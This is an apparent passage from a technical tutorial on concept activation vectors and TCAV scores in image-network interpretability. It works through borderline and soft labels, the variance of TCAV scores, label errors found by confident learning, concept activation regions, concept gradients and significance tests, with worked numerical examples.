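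The fourth step checks whether the turn in the concept direction affects the conceptual sensitivity. If the gradient of a class score in the two-unit layer is (1, −3), the sensitivity without the doubtful picture is 1. The SVM gives −0.45 if the doubtful picture counts as a concept example and 2.24 if it counts as a comparison picture, so the label determines the sign. The difference of means, with 30 clear pictures on each side, gives 0.95 and 1.05, respectively.

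| Turn from relabelling, compared with resampling | Does the conclusion change? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Similar or smaller | No | Report the result and the number of doubtful pictures |
| Similar or smaller | Yes | Collect more clear examples, because the conclusion is fragile anyway |
| Larger | No | Report that the result holds under either labelling |
| Larger | Yes | Find out why people disagree before reporting one result |

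### A fault or a second meaning

If relabelling a borderline picture changes the conclusion, the cause may be a fault in the fit or an ambiguity in the concept. The fit is at fault if the label is in doubt for reasons unrelated to the meaning of "striped", such as a blurred picture or a striped object that is tiny or half hidden. A method that gives such a picture 44% of the weight on its side is reacting to noise. The analyst can leave the picture out, give it a soft label or use the difference of means instead.

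A direction's sensitivity to borderline labels is informative if people apply the word by different criteria. Hampton describes an experiment in which people read about the offspring of two zebras that, after a special diet, looked and behaved like a horse. Only a third, going by parentage, said it was really a zebra. Most went by appearance, so the word "zebra" covers at least two concepts. This difference would not show up in a method that returned almost the same vector whichever group labelled the examples. The difference of means can have this problem when few pictures are doubtful. When many are, it returns a mixture of the two concepts that may represent neither.

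Labels from several people help to show whether people are unsure about a picture or have settled views that differ. Suppose nobody has a settled view, and each person says "yes" with probability $q$ whenever asked. Two people then disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, and one person asked twice gives different answers with the same probability. With $q = 0.53$, both rates are about 50%. If people contradict each other much more often than they contradict themselves, they have settled views that differ.

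People with stable views about which pictures are striped may differ only in strictness. They would all rank the pictures in the same order, from most to least striped, but stop accepting them at different points, so a strict person's choices would all be among a lenient person's. If one person accepts plaid but rejects corrugated iron, and another does the reverse, no single order fits both. They are looking for different things, and the analyst should fit a separate CAV for each meaning and give each CAV its own name.

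### Soft labels

A soft label gives the probability that a picture shows the concept, instead of a yes or no. If the label is $q$ and logistic regression predicts the probability $p$, the picture's weight is $q - p$. A doubtful picture with $p = 0.5$ has a weight of 0.5 if its label is 1, 0.2 if its label is 0.7, and 0 if its label is 0.5. In the two-unit example, a label of 0.5 leaves the direction at (1, 0), the same as without the picture.

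Soft labels also work with the regression form of the difference of means, $\mathrm{cov}(a,t)/\mathrm{var}(t)$, because the labels $t$ don't have to be 0 or 1. With 30 clear pictures on each side, a label of 0.7 for the picture at (0, 2) turns the vector by 0.4 degrees, compared with 0.9 degrees for a label of 1.

It is difficult to express a person's uncertainty about an example as a probability. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, using concept bottleneck models and a related design. A person can correct such a model by replacing its score for a concept with their own judgement. In CUB, a popular collection of bird photographs, annotators had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Nobody knows what probability they meant by "probably", and the value that Collins and colleagues assumed could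 change the model's accuracy dramatically.

The number chosen to represent "probably" also affects a CAV. For a doubtful picture with $p = 0.5$, reading "probably" as 0.9 gives the picture twice as much weight as reading it as 0.7. "Probably" also doesn't specify which alternatives the annotator had in mind. Someone who is unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed may be certain that it isn't rounded. Spreading the doubt over every beak shape made the corrections less useful.

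Collins and colleagues therefore asked people for probabilities directly. They recruited 89 participants, who each described two bird pictures on 28 attributes, such as wing colour, by dragging bars to show how likely each option was. Most of the 4,984 resulting annotations came from reasonably well-calibrated people, meaning that options to which they gave 70% were correct about 70% of the time. A few participants were very poorly calibrated, and on average people gave too little to unlikely options and too much to likely ones. (The "correct" answers were averages for each species, so a person who rightly reported that a tail was hidden could look miscalibrated.)

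Training on uncertain labels made the models cope better with uncertain corrections, but labels that were too soft did harm. Even the models trained this way had trouble with the new annotations, and some human corrections turned a right answer into a wrong one. These results suggest that an analyst should try more than one way of converting words to numbers, but they concern whole models trained on concept labels, so they don't show that soft labels improve a CAV.

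The share of people who say "yes" is a simpler soft label, and it avoids asking anyone for a probability. However, a picture that everyone is unsure about can get the same label of 0.5 as one that divides people into two confident groups. Before averaging the answers, the analyst should therefore check them individually for signs that people understand the concept in different ways.

### Moving the examples away from the boundary

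Another approach is to change the pictures themselves so that none of them is near the boundary. Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*, alter every input $x$ slightly before recording its activations:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla h(x)\right) ,$$

where $h$ is the score of the class that the network predicts for $x$. This raises each pixel value that increases the score, and lowers each one that decreases it, by the same small amount $\epsilon$. Concept examples and random inputs usually have different predicted classes, so the change should push their activations apart. The method also fits ten classifiers on different random inputs and averages their vectors.

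Soni and colleagues tested the method by using the CAVs to retrieve pictures. A good "fins" vector, for example, should find the sharks in a collection. The table shows the share of relevant pictures that the vectors from the network VGG16 found, over 50 random seeds. The last column is the ordinary standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$, which is what averaging ten independent results would give without changing the pictures.

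| Concept | Ordinary CAV, mean | Altered, mean | Ordinary CAV, standard deviation | Altered, standard deviation | Expected from averaging alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 18.35% | 76.83% | 11.08 | 3.44 | 3.50 |
| Cat's tail | 51.92% | 80.60% | 20.85 | 6.40 | 6.59 |
| Cat's fur | 42.92% | 56.36% | 10.55 | 3.98 | 3.34 |

The altered vectors are much steadier, but averaging could account for almost all of the improvement. The comparison is rough because the method averages vectors, not retrieval rates. A second version of the method also averages fits, and it makes the random activations perpendicular to those of the concept examples. It was less steady for tails, with a standard deviation of 12.88.

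The higher retrieval rates are also hard to interpret. Strengthening the predicted class of a picture of fins probably adds evidence for "shark" to its activations. A vector that partly represents "shark" will retrieve more pictures of sharks, whether or not it represents fins better. For a doubtful picture, the change also replaces an example that people were unsure about with one that the network classifies more easily. This may help retrieval, but it doesn't settle how the original picture should count.

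### Inputs with almost no sensitivity

A TCAV score can be unstable even if nobody doubts any of the examples. The instability then comes from the class pictures on which the analyst measures sensitivity. Wenkmann and Garreau call the unstable pictures "borderline points". Their sensitivity is near zero, whether or not their class membership is in doubt. Even a clear photograph of a zebra is a borderline point if moving its activations along the "striped" CAV barely changes the zebra score.

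Let $s$ be the value on which a picture's conceptual sensitivity settles as the number of random comparison inputs, $N$, grows. By the 1/*N* law, the scatter around $s$ has a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ depends on the picture. The chance that a given fit produces a positive sensitivity is therefore about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}\right) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows this for $s = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 1$. The TCAV score counts a picture as 1 or 0, and the last column gives the variance of that count.

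| N | Variance of the sensitivity | Chance of a positive sign | Variance of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 53% | 0.249 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 58% | 0.244 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 74% | 0.194 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 98% | 0.022 |

When the number of random inputs rises from 10 to 100, the variance of the sensitivity falls by 90%, but the variance of the count falls by only 2%, so the variance of a TCAV score can level off while the CAV keeps getting steadier. Because all the class pictures share one CAV, the pictures with near-zero sensitivity can also change sign together. If the sensitivities of ten pictures out of 100 are equally likely to be positive or negative, the score has a standard deviation of 0.016 if their signs change independently and 0.05 if they all change together.

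Wenkmann and Garreau argue that this variance need not fall as $N$ grows. That can happen only if the sensitivity for some pictures converges to exactly zero while still varying between positive and negative, which would be a coincidence. If the sensitivity converges to any other value, the variance eventually falls, although this may take far more random inputs than anyone uses.

Their measurements on ResNet-50, for the same layer and concepts as before, fit this account. The variance of the TCAV score followed a curve of the form $a/N + b$, as the variance of the CAV did.

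| Method | Fitted variance of the TCAV score | N = 10 | N = 300 | Constant's share at N = 300 | Constant's share for the CAV itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0396/N + 0.00134 | 0.0053 | 0.0015 | 91% | 80% |
| Difference of means | 0.0429/N + 0.000329 | 0.0046 | 0.0005 | 70% | 31% |

For logistic regression, the score may level off largely because the CAV does. The difference of means provides stronger evidence, since its CAV was still becoming steadier when the score had nearly stopped improving. The effect isn't universal, as the difference-of-means score had a fitted constant of practically zero in one layer of the BERT sentiment classifier.

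Adding random inputs to each fit is thus an inefficient way to stabilise a TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the available random inputs into separate subsets, fitting a CAV on each and averaging the scores. When they did this with 2,000 random inputs, the variance of the average score fell as the number of subsets grew.

The fitted curves show why this works. With $R$ random inputs in total, each subset has $R/k$ of them, so a single score has variance $ak/R + b$. Averaging $k$ independent scores divides this by $k$:

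$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{a}{R} + \frac{b}{k} .$$

Splitting the inputs into subsets leaves the first term unchanged and reduces the second. With the logistic regression values and $R = 2{,}000$, the standard deviation of the average score is 0.012 for ten subsets and 0.007 for fifty. A single fit on all 2,000 inputs would have a standard deviation of 0.037 if the curve still holds at that size. More subsets take longer to compute. In the Captum software, computing time rises by a factor of about 1.5 each time the number of subsets doubles.

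Very small subsets of random inputs pull the average score towards 0.5, even when the average looks steady. With $\sigma = 1$, a picture whose sensitivity settles at 0.2 has a positive sign in almost every fit with 200 random inputs, but in only 74% of fits with ten. Other uses of a CAV, such as changing a network's activations, require the direction itself to be stable, and for these Wenkmann and Garreau advise using more random inputs per fit.

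Averaging over runs can show the effect of a doubtful label only if the analyst varies the labels between runs. Reporting how many class pictures keep the same sign across refits also helps. For example, "70% positive, 10% negative and 20% undecided" is more informative than an average score of 0.8.

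## When the classifier disagrees with the human label

Suppose an annotator labelled a photograph of a deckchair "striped", but the concept classifier classifies its activation as not striped. The label is evidence of how one person applied the word on one occasion. The classifier's boundary is a plane that the analyst fitted to examples a person chose, and the network never uses it. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that the network has a different concept of stripes, or that it has one at all.

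The disagreement may come from the offset $b$ rather than the CAV. If the deckchair scores −0.1 and nearly all the plain pictures score below −1, the classifier has ranked it sensibly and $b$ is slightly off. The analyst should check this first.

### Only held-out pictures count

A classifier can agree with the labels it was fitted to even if those labels are nonsense. In a layer with $d$ units, the analyst can adjust $d + 1$ numbers, the $d$ weights and the offset. To reproduce the labels $t_i$ (+1 or −1) of $n$ pictures, it is enough to solve

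$$w \cdot a_i + b = t_i , \qquad i = 1, \dots, n .$$

These are $n$ linear equations in $d + 1$ unknowns. If $n$ is at most $d + 1$ and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the equations are independent and have a solution for every choice of labels. With two units, for example, a line can fit all eight labellings of three points that don't lie on a line. For the four corners of a square, a line can fit 14 of the 16 labellings, all except the two where opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels.

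With more points the guarantee ends, but perfect fits remain common for a while. A plane fits

$$2 \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

of the $2^n$ labellings of $n$ points in general position, which is exactly half of them when $n = 2(d+1)$. In a layer with 199 units, a plane can therefore fit half of all possible labellings of 400 pictures. If an annotator calls a plain wall "striped" by mistake, a classifier with a weak penalty in a wide layer will put the wall on the striped side, and nobody will notice a disagreement.

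Cross-validation solves this problem. The analyst divides the pictures into, say, five parts, fits the classifier on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every picture has a score from a classifier that was not fitted to it. Near-duplicates, such as frames from one video, should stay in the same part. Otherwise, the classifier may score a picture after being fitted to a near-copy with the same label.

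### Seven causes and their tests

A disagreement on a held-out picture can have at least seven causes.

| Cause | Example | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A plain wall labelled "striped" by a slip | Ask fresh annotators | They agree that it isn't striped |
| Borderline case | A plaid shirt | Ask fresh annotators, twice | They disagree or change their answers |
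| Unfamiliar kind of example | A striped beach hut, when all the examples were animals and clothes | Add ten striped huts and refit | Other striped huts move to the correct side |
| Confound | A plain shirt in a shop, when most striped examples came from shops | Edit out the shop and keep the shirt | The shirt changes sides |
| Noisy fit | An ordinary striped towel near the boundary | Refit on resampled examples | The towel changes sides from fit to fit |
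| Concept absent at this layer | A crowd, for the concept "person" in an early layer | Fit classifiers at other layers | Linear and non-linear classifiers fail here, but work elsewhere |
| Concept present but not linearly separable | A pumpkin, for "orange" in a layer that orders colours from red to yellow | Fit a non-linear classifier at the same layer | It succeeds where the linear one fails |

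Refitting is the easiest test, so it should come first. The analyst resamples both sets of examples, always leaving out the disputed picture, and refits the classifier each time. If the picture falls on the wrong side in 55 of 100 refits, the disagreement is probably noise. If it falls on the wrong side in 97, resampling noise is an unlikely explanation, but the other six causes remain possible, since a confound can produce the same error in every refit.

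New annotators should not see the classifier's output, because it could influence their labels. They should also label some pictures on which the classifier and the first annotator agreed. Otherwise the analyst can't find cases where the first annotator was wrong and the classifier made the same mistake.

A matched edit changes one feature of a picture and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the analyst edits the plain shirt in the shop to make all four combinations of pattern and setting, and the classifier gives these scores:

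| | In a shop | In a street |
|---|---|---|
| Striped shirt | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Plain shirt | 0.8 | −0.6 |

Adding stripes raises the score by 1.3 and adding the shop raises it by 1.4, so the classifier gives the shop slightly more weight. This explains why it classifies a plain shirt in a shop as striped. Sorting other pictures by their similarity to the CAV can help identify which features to edit. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector included business clothing.

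When the table marks a concept "absent" in an early layer, the concept is usually present but hard to read from a few hundred examples. A layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it can lose information about the picture but can't add any. If a classifier can read a concept in a late layer, the earlier layers must have contained the information too, even if the classifier could not use it in that form. Kim and colleagues found that held-out accuracy for simple concepts such as colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers. When a concept is marked "absent" in a late layer, the network may have discarded it because it doesn't help distinguish the classes.

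### How often the label is wrong

The chance that a disagreement means a wrong label depends on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, and the classifier errs on 10% of held-out pictures, whether or not the label is correct. Among 1,000 pictures, 30 have wrong labels. The classifier classifies 27 of these correctly, so it disagrees with their labels. It also misclassifies 97 of the 970 correctly labelled pictures. The label is therefore wrong in 27 of the 124 disagreements, or 22%. If the classifier errs on only 2% of pictures, the label is wrong in 60% of the disagreements.

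In general, if a share $p$ of the labels is wrong and the classifier errs at rate $e$,

$$P(\text{wrong label} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{p(1-e)}{p(1-e) + (1-p)e} .$$

When $e = p$, a disagreement is equally likely to be the annotator's mistake or the classifier's. It is more likely to be the annotator's only if the classifier is more accurate than the labels.

The analyst can observe the disagreement rate $D$ but not $e$, because some disagreements are wrong labels that the classifier gets right. In the first example $D$ is 12.4%, and solving for the error rate gives $e = (D - p)/(1 - 2p)$, or 10% again. Wrong labels can account for at most $p/D$ of the disagreements. Nicolson and colleagues' classifiers for skin features, fitted against "absent" pictures, disagreed with the label on 25 to 40% of held-out pictures. If 3% of those labels were wrong, at most 12% of the disagreements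 could have been label errors.

The formula fails if the classifier tends to get the same pictures wrong as the annotators. Blurred pictures can mislead both. Systematic labelling mistakes are worse, because the classifier learns them from the examples. If annotators label all corrugated iron "striped", the classifier does the same on held-out pictures. In the next table, the classifier's error rate on correctly labelled pictures stays at 10%, and only how often it repeats a wrong label changes.

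| Wrong labels that the classifier repeats | Wrong labels that appear as disagreements, out of 30 | Share of disagreements with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 27 | 22% |
| 50% | 15 | 13% |
| 80% | 6 | 6% |

When the classifier learns a mistake that many labels share, it agrees with most of the wrong labels, so disagreements don't reveal them. Each disagreement is also weaker evidence that the label is wrong. Cross-validation doesn't help, because the held-out labels contain the same mistake.

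### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use disagreements systematically to find wrong labels. Their method starts with held-out probabilities from any classifier. For each class $j$, it computes a threshold $t_j$, the average probability of class $j$ among the examples labelled $j$. If an example with a different label has a probability of at least $t_j$ for class $j$, the method counts it as a likely member of $j$. (If it passes several thresholds, the most probable class wins.)

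For instance, suppose the classifier gives pictures labelled "striped" an average probability of 0.90 of being striped, and pictures labelled "plain" an average probability of 0.70 of being plain. The method flags a picture labelled "striped" if its probability of being plain is 0.75, which is above 0.70. It doesn't flag a picture labelled "plain" whose probability of being striped is 0.75, because that is below 0.90. A single cut-off of 0.5 would flag both. The separate thresholds correct for a classifier that is generally more confident about one class.

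The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. These conditions allow errors in the probabilities as long as no error moves an example across a threshold. The paper also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the picture's true class. This assumption fails for borderline examples, since people are more likely to mislabel a plaid shirt than a plain one.

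One test of the method used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 20% of the labels changed in a way that fitted the method's assumption. The default version found 86 to 88% of the wrong labels, and 67 to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Another test checked 500 flagged pictures from ImageNet's training set, which kept its original labels. Of these, 58% had a label error, several valid labels, or a flaw in the list of classes, such as separate classes for "missile" and "projectile".

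Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller later ran a larger check in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They used confident learning to flag examples in ten widely used test sets, then showed each flagged example to five crowd workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers confirmed it. The table shows five of the ten sets.

| Test set | Flagged examples checked | Labels judged wrong | Share of checked | Estimated error rate in the whole set |
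|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, the workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels, and the estimated error rate was at least 3.3%. On CIFAR-10 they rejected only 20%, below the two thirds in the experiment with altered labels. The odds formula predicts such a drop, because only about 0.5% of the real labels were found to be wrong, compared with 20% in the experiment.

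A rejected label isn't always a plain mistake. A majority of workers chose the algorithm's suggested label for 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet pictures. A majority said that both labels applied to 597 pictures and that neither applied to 293, and there was no majority for the other 598. The method also flagged some correct labels on unusual pictures, such as a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside a cockpit, which was labelled as an aeroplane.

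Many of the labels that the algorithm had not flagged were also wrong. Experts reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures, and judged 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones to be wrong. Since the algorithm had flagged 11% of the pictures, about three quarters of the wrong labels were in the unflagged group, and the team raised its estimate of the share of wrong labels in the whole set from 6% to nearly 20%. More than half of the errors in the unflagged group involved pictures to which two labels applied, which would not count as errors for a yes-or-no concept such as "striped".

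Northcutt and colleagues also report evidence that networks reproduce systematic label errors. They ranked 34 networks on the ImageNet pictures for which workers had agreed on a correction. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. This suggests that larger networks learn more of the annotators' mistakes, but the selection of pictures may explain part of the result. The team had used ResNet-50 to flag the pictures, so the set contains only cases where that network's prediction was better than the label. ResNet-50 itself ranked second on the corrected labels, behind the closely related ResNet-18.

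*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) independently checked confident learning on CIFAR-10 by comparing its output with labels that record how much people disagree about each picture. The errors that confident learning found did not closely match those that people recognised. The method is therefore useful for deciding which pictures people should recheck first, but it shouldn't overrule them. All these results come from class labels and full classifiers. A concept classifier fitted to 50 examples will usually be less accurate, so more of its disagreements with human labels will be its own mistakes.

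### A concept spread over several regions

If the classifier and the human label still disagree after relabelling and refitting, there may be no plane in that layer that separates examples of the concept from other examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Concept Activation Regions* that a network can separate its classes with planes even when no plane separates a concept that some of the classes share. In their example, a network could separate tigers, zebras, lions and cows from one another without any plane separating the striped animals from the unstriped ones.

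For example, suppose a layer has two units, with tigers at (1, 1), lions at (1, −1), zebras at (−1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A line can separate any one class from the other three, but no line can separate the striped animals, tigers and zebras, from lions and cows. If tigers and zebras were both on the positive side, their scores would sum to $2b > 0$, because their coordinates cancel. If lions and cows were both on the negative side, their scores would also sum to $2b$, but this time $2b$ would have to be negative.

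The difference of means fails less obviously. Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so the difference is zero, and with real pictures the vector would be only noise. This happens because "striped" points in opposite directions for cats and for hoofed animals. Tigers minus lions is (0, 2) and zebras minus cows is (0, −2), and the two cancel when the pairs are combined.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the plane with a region, the concept activation region (CAR). They use a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large when two activations are close together, and compare how densely the two sets of examples surround a point $a$:

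$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(a, a_i^{C}) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(a, a_i^{N}) ,$$

where $a_i^{C}$ are the concept examples and $a_i^{N}$ an equal number of comparison inputs. With the kernel $\kappa(a, a') = e^{-\lVert a - a' \rVert^2/2}$, a new tiger at (1, 0.5) has a density of 0.46 from the striped animals and 0.22 from the others. The difference is 0.24, so the picture counts as striped. In practice the method draws the boundary with a kernel SVM, which needs only some of the examples to classify a new picture.

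The TCAR score, which replaces the TCAV score, is the share of a class's pictures whose activations fall inside the region. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared linear and kernel classifiers on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird photographs. They fitted both kinds to 200 concept examples and 200 comparison inputs, and tested them on 100 others. The kernel classifier was substantially more accurate, especially in later layers. In two earlier layers of the bird network, some concept classifiers were no better than chance.

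The TCAR scores also matched the share of each class that shows the concept, according to human annotations. The correlations were 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV scores. For example, TCAV linked American crows with yellow wings. But this comparison favours TCAR, which measures how often a concept is present in a class, so any accurate concept classifier will do well. TCAV is meant to measure whether the class score depends on the concept. A network could represent the stripes of every zebra without using them to compute the zebra score, and the TCAR score would still be 1.

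It isn't clear how often real layers resemble the example with four animals. The separability argument applies to class averages as well as to single pictures. In a layer with at least three units, a plane can split four class averages in any way, unless they lie in one plane. For 200 bird species, 199 units are enough to split the averages this way. A linear classifier can still fail if the pictures scatter widely around their class averages, or if there are too few examples to find the right plane. The analyst should therefore give the linear classifier more examples before concluding that a concept isn't linearly separable. If its held-out accuracy keeps rising, the earlier disagreements came from a noisy fit. In the paper's own medical example, a linear classifier recognised five grades of prostate cancer in a network's activations with 90 to 100% accuracy, so that example didn't need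 a curved boundary.

In cognitive science, Peter Gärdenfors had already proposed that natural concepts are convex regions in a space of qualities such as colour and size, meaning that everything between two members of a concept also belongs to it. The half of activation space on one side of a plane is convex, but a convex concept need not be linearly separable. Orange lies between red and yellow, so marking it off takes two boundaries. The region containing tigers and zebras in the example isn't convex, because the midpoint between them is also the midpoint between lions and cows. This doesn't contradict Gärdenfors, because his dimensions are perceived qualities, not the units of a network.

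### Concept gradients

A region has no single perpendicular, so an analyst who wants to measure sensitivity needs another definition. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, let the direction vary from one input to the next. They train a concept model $g$, which may be non-linear, to predict how strongly the concept is present from the activations $a$. The smallest step that raises $g$ by one unit, to a first approximation, is $\nabla g / \lVert \nabla g \rVert^2$. The resulting change in the class score $h_k$ is the concept gradient:

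$$\mathrm{CG}(a) = \frac{\nabla g(a) \cdot \nabla h_k(a)}{\lVert \nabla g(a) \rVert^2} .$$

If $g$ is linear, its gradient is the same vector $w$ everywhere, and the concept gradient is the ordinary conceptual sensitivity divided by the length of $w$. The sign is the same, so the TCAV score doesn't change.

To build $g$, Bai and colleagues copy the network and retrain its last layer to predict the concept labels. They then retrain one more layer at a time, working backwards, until held-out accuracy stops improving. They take the gradients at the layer just before the retrained part, where the copy and the original still have the same activations.

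In one test, a small network learned to compute $0.3633\sin(0.5388x_0) + 0.2271\sin(0.9198x_1)$ from the inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$. The two sines were the concepts, so the correct sensitivities are 0.3633 and 0.2271 for every input. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for concept gradients and between 0.035 and 0.066 for CAVs, depending on the layer. Both sines only increase over the range of inputs used, so a plane in the input space could separate high values from low ones. The test shows that a fixed direction misses changes in how fast a concept increases, which is a different problem from the one with the tigers and zebras.

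On CUB, the collection of bird photographs, Bai and colleagues ranked 112 attributes by their importance for each picture and measured what share of the bird's labelled attributes were in the top 30. A random ranking would place 27% there. Concept gradients placed about 98% there in all three networks, and TCAV placed 61 to 73%. The paper's introduction gives a much smaller advantage, 6%, for the best layers. Like the TCAR correlations, this measure rewards a method for detecting attributes that are present. A network might recognise a species by its beak alone, and a method that correctly showed this would score badly.

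### The cost of a flexible boundary

The more a concept classifier can compute, the less we can learn about the network from its success. A large enough classifier could learn to recognise stripes from the pixels alone, which would show only that the pictures contain stripes. Retraining several layers on concept labels has the same problem to a lesser degree. Comparing the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after training on arbitrary control labels helps to show how much comes from the classifier itself.

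A flexible classifier can also learn a list of classes instead of a concept. In the CUB experiments, every picture of a species has the same attribute labels, which come from a majority vote. A classifier that recognised each species and looked up its wing colour would get every held-out picture right, if it had seen the species in training. Linear classifiers can also do this in a wide layer, but kernel classifiers can do it more easily. The remedy is to hold out whole species. For "striped", the analyst could fit the classifier to tigers and zebras and test it on okapis.

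There is also no longer a single direction to report, add to the activations or remove from them. Suppose a layer has one unit, $a$, that runs from red at 0 to yellow at 2. The concept model for "orange" is $g(a) = 1 - (a-1)^2$, and a class score rises by 1 whenever $a$ does. The concept gradient is then 5 at $a = 0.9$ and −5 at $a = 1.1$, although the two colours are almost the same. Both values are correct, because becoming more orange means moving towards yellow at 0.9 and towards red at 1.1, so no single number describes how the class score depends on orange.

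A non-linear classifier is most useful as a test of the linear one. If both have similar held-out accuracy, the analyst can keep the concept activation vector (CAV) and look for other causes of the disagreements. If the non-linear classifier is still clearly more accurate with more examples and on held-out classes, the concept may need several directions, such as one for striped cats and one for striped hoofed animals.

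### When an expert disagrees with the network

The medical case in the original TCAV paper involves a different kind of disagreement. Kim and colleagues studied a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors assign these grades by looking for signs such as small aneurysms and laser scars. For grade 4, the signs doctors use had high TCAV scores, and one they don't use had a low score.

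For grade 1, the mild form, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade also had a relatively high score. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at grade 1. She objected to what the model appeared to rely on when it assigned the grade. She wasn't disputing whether any photograph showed the aneurysms, and the concept classifier had not contradicted a label, so relabelling examples or moving the concept boundary would not have addressed her objection.

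Her objection relies on the CAV, which may also be picking up other signs of disease in the same eyes. One independent observation supports her reading. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, as we would expect if it gave too much weight to a sign of moderate disease.

Kim and colleagues had a stronger check in an experiment with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had captions written on them. They trained four networks, varying how often the caption was correct, and then tested them on pictures without captions. Accuracy on cabs stayed high, so the networks had relied mainly on the image, which matched the TCAV scores. A similar test for the retina would be to edit the aneurysms out of photographs of mild cases and see whether the predicted grade falls.

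## Tests of whether the direction is the intended concept

A "striped" CAV can separate held-out pictures well and still point partly towards clothing or animals. Several tests can reveal this, but none covers all four kinds of reliability.

### The repeated-run significance test

Kim and colleagues proposed a significance test to weed out meaningless vectors. The analyst keeps the concept examples and refits the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures. Each refit gives a TCAV score. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, in either direction, by more than chance would explain. For $R$ refits with average score $\bar T$ and standard deviation $s$, the test statistic is

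$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{R}} .$$

Testing several hypotheses raises the risk of a false alarm, so Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They divide by 2, which would lower a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. An analyst who tests 20 concepts in each of five layers would need to divide by 100.

The analyst chooses the number of refits, and choosing more can make the same small effect statistically significant. Suppose the average score is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.10. With 20 refits, $t$ is 0.9, which is far from significant. With 500 refits, $t$ is 4.5, and the chance of a value that large if the true average were 0.5 is about 1 in 100,000.

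A more serious problem is that every refit uses the same concept examples. Suppose an analyst labels 50 arbitrary photographs "striped". Their average activation differs from that of other photographs by chance, and every refit includes the same chance difference. For the difference of means in a layer with many units, two refits have a cosine similarity of about $N/(n+N)$, where $n$ is the number of concept examples and $N$ is the number of random pictures per refit. With $n = 50$, the similarity is 0.5 for $N = 50$ and 0.91 for $N = 500$. The TCAV scores can therefore be consistent even when the examples have nothing in common. If the examples share a confound, such as clothing, the vectors from all 500 refits contain it.

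In the last layers of the image networks ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, every TCAV score is exactly 0 or 1, whatever the concept. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* that only averaging and a linear step follow these layers. The gradient there is therefore the same for every picture, and a score of 1 means only that the CAV and the gradient are less than 90 degrees apart.

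In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) replace the t-test with a permutation test. They shuffle the labels of the concept examples and comparison inputs, refit the CAV, and repeat this up to 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled fits whose score is at least as far from 0.5 as the score from the original labels. The shuffled fits are a better baseline because they include the accidental scores that arbitrary sets of pictures produce.

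To measure false alarms, they chose pairs of concept and class that seemed unrelated, such as textures and great white sharks. TCAV found a significant effect in every case with the t-test and in 60% of cases with the permutation test. Their own sensitivity measure, which takes a finite step along the CAV, found one in 13% of cases, and in none after correction for multiple tests. But nobody knows whether these concepts are irrelevant. ImageNet also has a class for tiger sharks, so a network might well use stripes to tell the two kinds of shark apart.

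*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) addresses the instability of scores when sensitivities are near zero. Instead of counting each picture as 1 or 0, it counts it as $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the picture's conceptual sensitivity, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the count rises with $S$. A picture with zero sensitivity counts as one half. For the five invented zebra pictures at the start, turning the CAV by three and a half degrees lowered the ordinary score from 0.8 to 0.6. With $\alpha = 2$, the same turn lowers the smooth score only from 0.70 to 0.68. Smoothing makes the score more repeatable, but it does this for a confounded vector too.

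### Held-out accuracy and control labels

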